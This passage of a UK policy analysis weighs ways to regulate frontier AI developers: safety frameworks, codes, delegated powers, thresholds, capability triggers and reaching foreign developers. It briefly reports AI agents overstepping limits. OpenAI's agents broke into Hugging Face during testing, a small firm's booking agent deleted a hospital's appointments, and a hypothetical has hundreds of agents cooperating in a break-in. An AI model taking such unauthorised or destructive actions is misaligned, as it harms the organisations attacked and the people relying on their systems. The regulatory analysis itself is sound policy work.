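The Adjudicator can fine a retailer up to 1% of its turnover but rarely reaches that stage. It opened no investigations between April 2022 and March 2025, and began one into Amazon soon afterwards. Most of the retailers who responded to the department's review liked this collaborative approach. Some suppliers took the lack of investigations as a sign that people were still afraid to complain, and the 2025 survey found that fear of retaliation was the main reason suppliers hesitated to report a problem.

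Smaller retailers remain outside the code. Some respondents to the review called the £1 billion threshold arbitrary and said it left out retailers with a lot of influence over their suppliers. But a retailer's turnover is at least related to the harm, because a jam maker can refuse an unfair demand from a village shop much more easily than one from Tesco. An AI developer's revenue is a much poorer guide to what somebody could do with its model.

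The groceries threshold also needs little maintenance, because the competition authority checks each year whether more retailers have crossed it. These checks have helped bring the number of retailers covered to 14.

### Requiring a framework and making the company follow it

California's SB 53 avoids choosing a standard by making large frontier developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights from theft. On most of these subjects, the developer must explain its approach, but the Act sets no minimum standard for it.

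A developer breaches the Act if it publishes no framework or fails to follow the one it has. The Attorney General has to prove this in court but can use the developer's own words. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for 30 days before release. If it releases a model after ten days of testing, it has plainly broken its framework. A vaguer promise would be much harder to enforce.

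SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer is carrying out its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could be useful when a company's conduct is ambiguous but its public account of that conduct is clear.

The company can update the framework at any time without official approval. It must review the document at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a company to weaken a promise, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later, though a court might hold it to the version that was public at the time. Parliament could close this gap by providing that a weaker promise takes effect only after publication, perhaps 60 days later.

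This technique is fast because legislators don't have to agree on what the frameworks should contain. SB 53 came into force about 19 months after the Seoul summit. The technique also keeps more of a voluntary code than any other, since whatever the company writes is enforceable until the company rewrites it. Smaller developers have no framework duty, so a smaller developer that voluntarily publishes an ambitious framework can abandon it without breaching this part of the Act.

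### A broad duty with a code beside it

The Online Safety Act 2023 sets out duties on illegal content in broad terms and requires Ofcom to write codes that recommend specific measures. A provider that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the duty. It can use other measures instead, but must keep a written record of what it did and how this meets the duty.

A company that departs from the code therefore does not break the law by doing so. To penalise it, Ofcom has to show that the company's measures fell short of the broad duty. Most companies will probably follow the code anyway, so that they do not have to argue that different measures meet the duty.

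In December 2020 the government published interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, which companies could choose whether to follow. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and the first binding duties under Ofcom took effect in March 2025, more than four years after the interim codes were published. By then Ofcom had written new codes with more than 40 measures (fewer for small, low-risk services), so the interim codes served mainly as preparation.

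Ofcom can revise a code without a new Act, but it must consult and then send the draft to the secretary of state, who can order changes in limited circumstances, such as for national security. Either House of Parliament then has 40 days to reject it. Ofcom had to start this process again when it proposed further measures in June 2025, three months after the first codes took effect.

A company that follows an out-of-date code still counts as complying. This would matter more for frontier models than for social networks, because new dangers can appear within months. A code written in early 2026 might have said little about hundreds of AI agents cooperating to break into another company. A developer that followed it could have been safe from prosecution or fines that July, even if its safeguards were plainly inadequate. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring developers to deal with any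 serious danger they know about, even if the code doesn't mention it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks similar but gives companies less protection. The AI Act sets the duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

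About 25 companies signed the whole code that summer, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developers but several small European firms. Some of these firms had little to do with frontier models and so gave up little by signing.

Until formal European standards exist, companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they have adequate alternatives. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Act presumes compliance only for companies that meet the formal standards, not for those that have just signed the code.

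The safety chapter keeps much of the Seoul approach, including company frameworks and risk levels that companies define for themselves. It adds details that the Seoul text left out. For instance, a signatory must send its first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Signatories must also normally have independent evaluators examine a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Smaller companies can use simpler methods and may be excused from some reporting.

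The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so Meta, which did not sign the code, faces the same maximum penalty as Google, but signing gives Google an easier way to show that it has complied.

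### A duty to have regard to a code

A weaker version of this technique obliges people only to consider the code. Ministers used something close to it in the Telecommunications (Security) Bill of 2021, which gave phone and internet companies broad duties to protect their networks and let the secretary of state issue codes on how to do so. Breaking a code would not in itself make a company liable, but Ofcom and the courts would have to take the code into account where relevant.

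A code has a good deal of force when the law requires people to have regard to it. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) explained that people must normally follow such guidance unless they have "cogent reasons" not to. If Ofcom suspected a company of departing from a telecoms code, it could make the company confirm or deny this and give its reasons, without first proving it.

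A duty to follow a code or explain why not would suit frontier AI fairly well. Suppose a code recommended that every developer appoint an executive in charge of risk. A company with eight staff could explain that its founder did the job and that an outside expert checked the results each quarter. A much larger company would struggle to justify the same arrangement. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise poor explanations. If it accepted too many of them, the code would in practice become voluntary again.

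The department wanted to issue the telecoms codes without a parliamentary procedure, because they would be highly technical and need frequent revision, and because guidance was "not legislative in character". The Lords committee called the absence of scrutiny unacceptable, since a code could influence whether a company faced a large fine or lost the right to provide its service. Ministers conceded, and the final Act gives either House 40 days to reject a draft code.

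### The dispute over delegated powers

The UK's device security law, the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, shows how far Parliament can delegate. Its first section leaves all three security requirements for the secretary of state to specify in regulations, which ministers made nine months later. Parliament knew roughly what to expect because the government had already announced its plans, but the Act would have let ministers choose quite different requirements.

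Regulations of this kind get much less scrutiny than a bill. Both Houses have to approve them under the affirmative procedure, while under the negative procedure they become law unless one House objects in time. In either case Parliament can normally only accept or reject the whole text, so an MP who supported a new safety duty but thought the compute threshold was too high could not propose a lower one.

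The Tony Blair Institute nevertheless wants thresholds and most other technical details settled outside the Act, including model access, test methods and reporting formats. It argues that a good threshold would probably have to combine several measures and change over time, so putting one in the Act would be premature.

Its example of how to do this well was the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Parliament set a standard that most people can understand, that self-driving cars are expected to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and left ministers to write the detailed safety principles. That model is attractive, but a frontier AI bill has no such obvious standard, because a system that a million people use at once has no human equivalent to compare it with. Parliament would have to find another way to say how much risk is too much, or leave ministers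 to decide that as well.

The Lords committee warns the House when a bill gives ministers too much power. It cannot change a bill, but governments often accept some of its recommendations. Its criticisms of recent technology bills tend to be specific, and several would apply directly to a frontier AI bill.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2022–23* (2022) accepted that ministers might sensibly want to recognise foreign security standards, but objected that the device security bill would let them treat a company as complying under any conditions they liked. The committee asked for a narrower power or for the affirmative procedure. The 2023 regulations record that both Houses approved them under the relevant section, so the committee appears to have secured the affirmative procedure.

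The committee also noticed that ministers had promised more than the bill required. The government said it would make manufacturers warn customers about serious security failures, but the bill only allowed ministers to make such a rule, and the committee wanted to oblige them to make it. A frontier AI law carries the same danger. An Act could give ministers the power to require testing before release, and the government could announce that testing was now on a statutory footing, without any minister ever using the power. American pressure or a change of prime minister would be enough to stop ministers from using it.

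The committee's strongest criticism was about enforcement. The bill carried fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and ministers could hand their enforcement powers to anyone, including a private body, by an agreement they need not publish. The committee wanted any such transfer to require regulations approved by both Houses. The same question would arise if ministers asked a private evaluator such as METR to inspect frontier developers on the government's behalf. Parliament would have good reason to want a say before a private body received legal powers over other companies, even though METR may well be the best organisation for the job.

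Turning AISI into a statutory body would also raise the question of who could abolish it. In 2021 ministers proposed creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky scientific projects, with a power to dissolve it by regulations after ten years. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee objected on the principle that only Parliament should abolish a body it had created. A similar power in a frontier AI bill would weaken AISI's independence, because a minister it had embarrassed could close it down.

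The argument has continued under Labour. The Product Regulation and Metrology Bill, which became law in 2025, gave ministers wide powers to rewrite product safety rules. An MP seeking to amend it called it a "skeleton Bill" and cited the Lords committee's criticisms, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. In June 2026 the committee examined a late payment bill that would let ministers exclude certain types of contract, and warned that wider exceptions would make the general rules less effective (Financial Institutions News, 2026). A power to exempt smaller developers from a frontier AI law would be open to the same objection.

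Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The committee did not ask Parliament to write password rules into an Act, and the Tony Blair Institute did not want ministers to have unlimited discretion. An Act could state which harms it is meant to prevent, require ministers to make regulations by a certain date, and leave the test methods and reporting formats to them. The two sides would have more trouble agreeing on the threshold, because a figure such as 10^25 FLOP is a technical detail that also determines which companies the law covers.

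Letting experts set the threshold would weaken accountability to Parliament. In a 2022 report, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee criticised a private member's bill on clean air that would have forced ministers to change pollution limits whenever certain expert bodies told them to. Ministers would have had to answer to Parliament for decisions made by experts who did not have to answer to it themselves. AISI would be in the same position as those experts if it could set the threshold for a frontier AI law. It would be better for AISI to publish a recommendation and for the minister to decide, with a duty to give reasons for rejecting it.

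## Foreign developers and the risk of losing access to their models

Whichever technique Parliament chose, it would be writing rules mainly for foreign companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are American, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the American and Chinese firms that build most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

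That is a little too pessimistic. Parliament can set conditions for doing business in Britain, as it does for foreign banks and carmakers, even though British inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

### What Parliament can do about a company abroad

Laws usually reach foreign companies by attaching duties to supply. The device security law covers a camera made in Shenzhen because somebody sells it in Britain. A frontier law could likewise apply once a developer offers a model to British customers, directly or through a cloud company. This works only if the developer wants those customers and the law clearly defines supply. OpenAI plainly supplies a British accountancy firm that pays for a subscription, but it is less clear that Z.ai supplies anyone in Britain when it puts a free model file on a website.

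A supply duty also starts too late for some risks. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and nobody in Britain had bought them. An Oxford workshop on the promised bill, which Caputo and colleagues wrote up in December 2024, suggested covering such cases by also applying the law to foreign companies whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain. That clause would be easy to write, but a company with no British business could ignore it.

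Fines have the same weakness. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. The site's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI or Google would find a fine harder to ignore, because they have offices and paying customers in Britain. But suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, 4% of it in Britain. A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover would cost $1 billion, or two and a half years of its British revenue. If the developer expected more than one such fine, it might leave the British market.

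Parliament could instead restrict what British customers use. In 2022 ministers ordered British phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers could enforce the order because the phone companies were in Britain, and the companies could comply without too much disruption because they could buy from Ericsson or Nokia. A hospital could probably replace one frontier model with a rival's, but not if several developers had left the British market at once. Such a ban would also hurt customers before developers, and inspectors would struggle to find every private copy of an open-weight model.

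### The argument between Reynolds and Byrne

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before release, much as regulators check aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter reported that she put annual global spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. That is more than 25,000 times AISI's budget of £80 million.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC the next day that such testing should not become a legal duty. He warned that Britain could take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law, he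 said (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Reynolds is surely right that a British Act would not slow down AI development in California or Beijing. But Metreweli had asked for tests, and the British government can learn from a test what a model can do whether or not anyone slows down. Reynolds's claim that no country can pass such a law alone is weaker, since two US states, California and New York, have each passed a frontier AI law. Reynolds presumably meant that no country could make a testing law work alone. Yet in October ministers had asked Parliament, through the cyber bill, for powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, so they must think some British rules can work abroad.

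Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is legally right, because a company based in one country can sell in another, although his committee's own report called the developers out of reach. But this doesn't answer Reynolds's main worry, that the companies would stop selling.

There is some reason to think foreign developers would stay. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham took this as support for global guardrails, but a company that wants the same rules everywhere may still object to extra ones in Britain.

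### AISI's access without a law

Reynolds was mostly discussing British customers' access to released models. AISI's access to unreleased models is a separate matter. Officials fear that creating a regulator could end the institute's early access to American tools, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites.

This fear is reasonable. A developer can now show AISI an unfinished model with serious faults and get useful advice. If the same officials could fine the developer, its lawyers might hand over only the finished model, on the last permitted day, with no technical help. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving enforcement to a different body. Participants in the Oxford workshop wanted AISI to continue its scientific work at arm's length from ministers, and left open who should regulate.

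But people who fear this also assume that voluntary access is fairly secure, and in 2026 it wasn't. At a July hearing, Byrne said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The same week, the Commons science committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI and other technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026).

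In late September, reports said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI their new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, but reversed that decision in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). By early December, AISI had tested two OpenAI tools and found they could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

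AISI therefore lost access for a time even though Britain had passed no law that anyone could have objected to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute depends on the laboratories' goodwill. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much access that goodwill provides. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament).

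A British Act might have made the autumn worse. If the White House forbids a company to show a model to British officials, and Parliament forbids the company to sell it in Britain until they have seen it, the company can obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. Reynolds's warning is most convincing in this case.

Drafters could lower the risk by letting ministers accept an American government test instead. The Oxford workshop similarly recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep direct powers for emergencies. The value of an American assurance is uncertain. In June Baroness Alexander of Cleveden told the Lords that a new executive order compelled developers to submit frontier models for review (Parallel Parliament (2026)), but Hess described the White House's review as voluntary.

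### The study of delayed releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of Britain. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

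Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Smith cited these figures as proof that regulation was already slowing British access. That is true, but the 7% gives a minor model that arrived late the same weight as an important one that never came. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could build on the model from the start. Meta delayed or withheld more than the other companies, about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

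The researchers counted 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle text. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. These causes are hard to judge from outside, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay.

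No company in the sample faced a British duty to submit a model for safety testing, so the 7% is not a forecast of what such a duty would do. The EU had more delays than Britain, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If that is right, the effect of a British safety law would depend a good deal on how quickly and clearly the regulator explained its requirements to companies. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers in both places should be "calibrated to the risk" of such delays.

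A testing duty could also delay British releases because tests take time. Suppose a developer now gives AISI each model 10 days before release, and an Act requires 30. If the developer kept its American timetable and released each model in Britain 20 days later, six releases a year would leave British customers one model behind for 120 days. Requiring developers to hand over models without a waiting period would avoid this delay, but AISI might then find a danger only after the model's release.

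Delays had become rarer by the end of the period, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now limit access more than European regulation does. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, a widely available model, and the version of Mythos that it offered to selected organisations.

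### What companies did in Europe and California

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but it did not withhold public models from Europe in early 2026, after the Act's duties took effect. The evidence is thin because the data cover only ten months of those duties and end before the Commission could fine anyone.

In California, companies have fought regulation in court and in Washington. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, sued over one Californian law, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says the case could end every AI transparency law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has also actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. But the large developers still sell in California, where several have their headquarters.

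Britain could not count on the same treatment. It has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, and it cannot act against a company's headquarters. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to give government testers every new frontier model before release, which is the duty Reynolds rejected. Their experience is good evidence that companies will tolerate having to publish frameworks and report incidents, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to compulsory testing.

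The Oxford workshop hoped for a "London Effect", in which companies would adopt British rules worldwide because one set of procedures is simpler than two. That could well happen with a rule that is easy to follow, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. OpenAI seems less likely to delay an American release by three weeks to suit Britain. So far Britain's influence has come more from expertise than from the size of its market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a leader in coordinating AI safety work between countries. Narayan told MPs in July that Britain should build up bargaining power by specialising in parts of the AI industry, such as chip design, but the timescale Narayan gave for having much more of it was five years.

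### Does copyright law already ban frontier training?

Narayan, the minister, said at the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain because of copyright, and that the country also lacked the power supply and data centres. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. A developer may train on material it owns or has a licence to use. Training on other people's work without permission may infringe their copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and it is usually up to the owners to sue. Narayan had a point about the practical difficulty, because licences for the large datasets that frontier models need would be expensive and hard to arrange.

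Copyright also does little to keep foreign models out of Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image model on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even a British developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. If Narayan's claim were correct, it would be a reason to regulate supply, since any frontier model on sale in Britain would have to come from abroad.

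### Who would be left to regulate

A frontier law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover no British-owned developer. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, and Narayan told MPs that the government was not trying to spend heavily on a frontier language model. The government prefers fields such as drug discovery, materials and computer vision, where many models would not count as general-purpose.

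A broader law, with duties on everybody who develops, adapts or deploys AI, would apply to many British people and organisations. The table compares it with the narrow law, using the example developers from earlier.

| Developer | Narrow law | Broad law | What a British regulator could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large American laboratory | Covered | Covered | Fine its British business, or restrict its sales |
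| B: Z.ai, in Beijing | Outside | Covered | Little, once the weights are public |
| C: removes safeguards | Outside | Covered | Nothing, unless it can find C in Britain |
| Three-person firm with a legal model | Outside | Covered | Inspect and fine it |
| E: tenants' chatbot | Outside | Covered | Inspect and fine it |

The two firms at the bottom are the least dangerous and the easiest to punish. A regulator under pressure to show results would be tempted to pursue them first, because it can inspect a small office in Leeds in an afternoon, while a case against Z.ai could take years and achieve nothing.

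Contracts could shift even more of the burden onto small firms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations deploying their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. If a broad law made A and E jointly responsible for the chatbot's mistakes, A could offer E a contract that made E pay for all of them. E would have little power to negotiate, because it needs A's model more than A needs its business.

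The narrow law would spare E these duties, but E would still face the risk that Reynolds described. If A withdrew from Britain to avoid testing, it would still have its other markets, but E would lose the model its whole product depends on.

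## Ways to close the gap, and what each would cost smaller firms

A frontier law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Developer A, the large laboratory, but miss the other four examples. Ministers want E's chatbot for tenants to be outside the law. The harder cases are B's efficient open-weight model, C's copy of it without safeguards, and D's DNA model. Six remedies could bring some of these three under the law, but most would also create work for harmless firms.

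| Remedy | Developers it could add to A | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold with light duties | B | Staff to read notices |
| Designation of risky developers | B, and C, D or E if the regulator notices them | Good information about small developers |
| Trigger based on tested capability | B and C, and D if a suitable biological test exists | Testers, and models to test before release |
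| Threshold based on the company | B, if the figure is low enough | Reliable accounts |
| Duties on particular uses | E, if its customers' use is on the list | Inspectors in each sector |
| General duty to prevent harm | B, C, D and E | Clear guidance, and time in court |

### A lower threshold with lighter duties

Parliament could add a second, lower threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European figure. Renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. A developer above this threshold would have to register, tell AISI two weeks before publishing a model's weights, and hand over a copy of the model for testing. Only developers above the higher threshold would need a full safety framework and outside audits.

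This would cover B. It would also cover D, which used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, if the drafters removed the restriction to general-purpose models. It would miss C, because no workable threshold can catch a modification that takes 10^17 FLOP. But if AISI tested B's model with the safeguards removed, it would learn in advance roughly what C's copy could do.

Registering might take a small company a day. The two-week wait would be a bigger burden, but Z.ai chose to wait that long before publishing GLM-5.3. If 500 models a year crossed the threshold and an official spent a day on each notice, the work would occupy two or three people. AISI could not test 500 models properly, so it would have to choose which ones to test.

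The EU already has a lower tier, at 10^23 FLOP, whose duties include having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of training data. An official could not learn from either that B's model is good at hacking, so British drafters would need to choose duties that address the danger they have in mind.

The lower threshold would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient, and lowering it further to keep up would bring many university projects onto the register.

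### Designating a small developer that poses a large risk

Parliament could instead keep the threshold and let a regulator extend the rules to individual developers below it. The European Commission has this power over individual models. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, drafted a similar power over small companies in her amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

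Her text appears in the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would have kept the bill's exclusion for small and micro digital providers, except for a firm whose service posed a risk "disproportionate to the size of the person" to public safety, national security or the systems behind essential activities. Either the Information Commission or AISI could have decided that a digital service posed such a risk, which would have given AISI a legal role it lacks today. Only the Information Commission could have decided this for managed service providers.

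Kidron proposed the same approach for data centres, which the bill covers according to their electrical capacity. The proposal would have let Ofcom add a smaller data centre if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Electrical capacity, like FLOP, is easy to measure but is a poor guide to who depends on a system.

The override would have worked in the case of the 12-person company whose booking agent deleted a hospital's appointments. It would have done less about B and C, because the size exclusion matters only for firms that provide a type of service the bill covers. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, therefore tabled another amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. It was a probing amendment, meant to draw out the government's view. With both changes, a regulator could probably have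 brought E under the bill, and B too if it sold access to a hosted model in Britain. C might still have fallen outside it, because it only puts a file online.

The phrase "disproportionate to the size of the person" would also have caused some trouble, because it is not obvious how much risk is proportionate to a firm with 12 staff. The sensible reading is that the regulator should ask whether a failure would do far more damage than one normally expects from so small a company. A court would probably adopt that reading, but a founder trying to work out whether the law applied would have little guidance.

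Lord Ravensdale, by contrast, proposed that regulators should not designate a supplier as critical merely because one essential operator depended on it. Regulators would have had to show a systemic risk, considering how many operators used the supplier and how easily those operators could replace it. Under that test, the booking company would not have been designated while it had only one hospital as a customer.

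The government argued, as Narayan had told MPs in February, that regulators could already bring in small firms as critical suppliers. This is reasonable for a company that sells directly to a hospital or power station, since a second route to the same result might only confuse people. But it deals poorly with a developer that publishes a dangerous model and supplies nobody in particular.

Designation also depends on the regulator noticing the developer in time. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. A shutdown order would come too late for a published model like B's. Designation would be more useful if developers had to give notice before publishing weights, because the regulator would then know which developers to consider.

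### What happened to small but risky websites

Parliament has already tried to write a law whose coverage doesn't depend only on size. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the largest social networks fall into Category 1, which carries extra duties such as giving adults more control over what they see. The original bill required a Category 1 service to meet conditions on both user numbers and functions. Baroness Morgan of Cotes persuaded the Lords to change "and" to "or", so that ministers could include a small service because of what it did, such as the suicide and hate forums that concerned campaigners.

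Under the 2025 regulations, every route to Category 1 still requires a minimum number of users. A service qualifies if it uses an algorithm to recommend content and has more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if it also lets users share other people's posts. A forum with 20,000 members cannot meet either threshold.

The reason lies in another part of the Act, which required ministers setting the conditions to consider how user numbers and functions affect how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. Ofcom's research linked wide spread to large services with recommendation systems, and Peter Kyle accepted its advice in December 2024, a month after promising the frontier AI bill. A forum can do terrible harm to a few people without spreading anything widely, so the required test tended to exclude the forums that had prompted the change. Ministers thought the Act prevented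 them from including these forums. Critics replied that Parliament had changed the wording precisely so that they could, and Clement-Jones moved a motion in the Lords regretting the omission.

The numbers could also have covered Wikipedia, a service few people had worried about. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, challenged the regulations in court because it feared that Category 1 duties would damage the encyclopedia. It lost in August 2025, though the judge warned that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and ministers to run the system in a way that seriously impeded Wikipedia.

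The Act's basic duties on illegal content still applied to the small forums. Ofcom's first investigation of an individual service under those duties, opened in April 2025, was into a suicide forum. That is a good argument for giving small developers a few basic duties instead of relying on ministers to move them into the top tier later.

If a frontier AI bill let ministers designate small developers but told them to consider how much compute a model used, they would probably end up with a list of large developers. To avoid this, the bill would have to tell them to consider how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. It could also make them publish a reason whenever they rejected AISI's advice to designate a developer.

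### Triggers based on tested capability

A capability trigger applies the law to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever it cost to train. Clement-Jones proposed a clause that would have allowed one in Britain. The clause would have let ministers define frontier systems by compute, capability or other matters, and given AISI powers to set standards, inspect and enforce. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* lists the clause as "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

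The clause was flexible enough to cover B, but ministers could also have used it to set only a compute threshold of 10^27 FLOP. It fitted poorly with Clement-Jones's other amendments, some of which responded to the Lords committee on delegated powers and would have removed ministers' powers to rewrite parts of the Act by regulations. His AI clause would have needed more detail to satisfy the same committee.

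The test itself is harder to write than the power. Suppose the law covered any model that could complete the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI uses. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten. If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

With 30 attempts, the chance that it never succeeds falls to about 4%. AISI paid $46 a run to test GLM-5.2. At that price, 30 attempts would cost about $1,400, so computing is not the main expense. But a much weaker model, with a true success rate of 1%, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Ministers would have to specify the number of attempts, the success rate that counts and the tools the model may use.

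They would also have to say who is responsible for a model that passes. E's chatbot runs on A's model, so a careless definition would make E a frontier developer. Putting the duty on whoever controls the weights would avoid this. It would also cover C, which controls its own copy, but C would be unlikely to volunteer for the test. D's model would need a separate test, because a model that generates DNA cannot attack a computer network.

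Capability triggers fit the danger better than any other remedy here, but they need a regulator with early access to models and very good testers. AISI has the testers, and it can test an open-weight model without permission after release, but by then the result comes too late to prevent copying. AISI would still need a compute threshold or a notice before publication to know which models to test first.

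### Rules based on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law should identify the large developers themselves, for example by their spending on AI research and development, and then regulate how those companies manage risk. A single model's training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what its developer can do. Some risks also arise inside the company before there is any product, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

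Under this approach, a company could not avoid the law by training ten medium-sized models instead of one large one. Its duties would cover all of them, as well as models it used only internally. The regulator would need accountants as well as engineers, but it would deal with the same few companies each year and could get to know them.

Spending is a better test than revenue for a company funded mainly by investors. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) on research and development in 2024, about seven times its revenue. A law that applied to companies spending more than $250 million in the previous year would have covered Z.ai from January 2025. If revenue grows as assumed earlier, a $500 million revenue test would not cover it until January 2029. A $1 billion spending threshold would have excluded Z.ai.

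C and D would stay outside at any plausible figure, since the danger they pose doesn't depend on how much they spend. The test could also catch a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software, so it would have to count only spending on general-purpose models. Companies would then have a reason to describe that spending as something else. A British regulator could check a listed company's claims against its published accounts, but would find it much harder to check those of a private company in Beijing.

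### Duties on uses

Parliament could also regulate organisations where an AI failure would do serious damage, instead of regulating developers. A hospital might have to test any AI agent before letting it change patients' records, whether the agent came from OpenAI or a firm with 12 staff. The duty would fall on an organisation that British inspectors can visit, and most small developers would be affected only when a customer asked them for evidence.

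Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the cyber bill in the Lords, tabled a power of this kind on national security grounds. As drafted, it lets ministers order an organisation that carries out an essential activity to stop using, remove or modify a vendor's goods or services. Ministers must believe that the use could create a risk to national security and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The power covers vendors of any size, based anywhere. Ministers could also require organisations to refer certain purchases to them for a decision.

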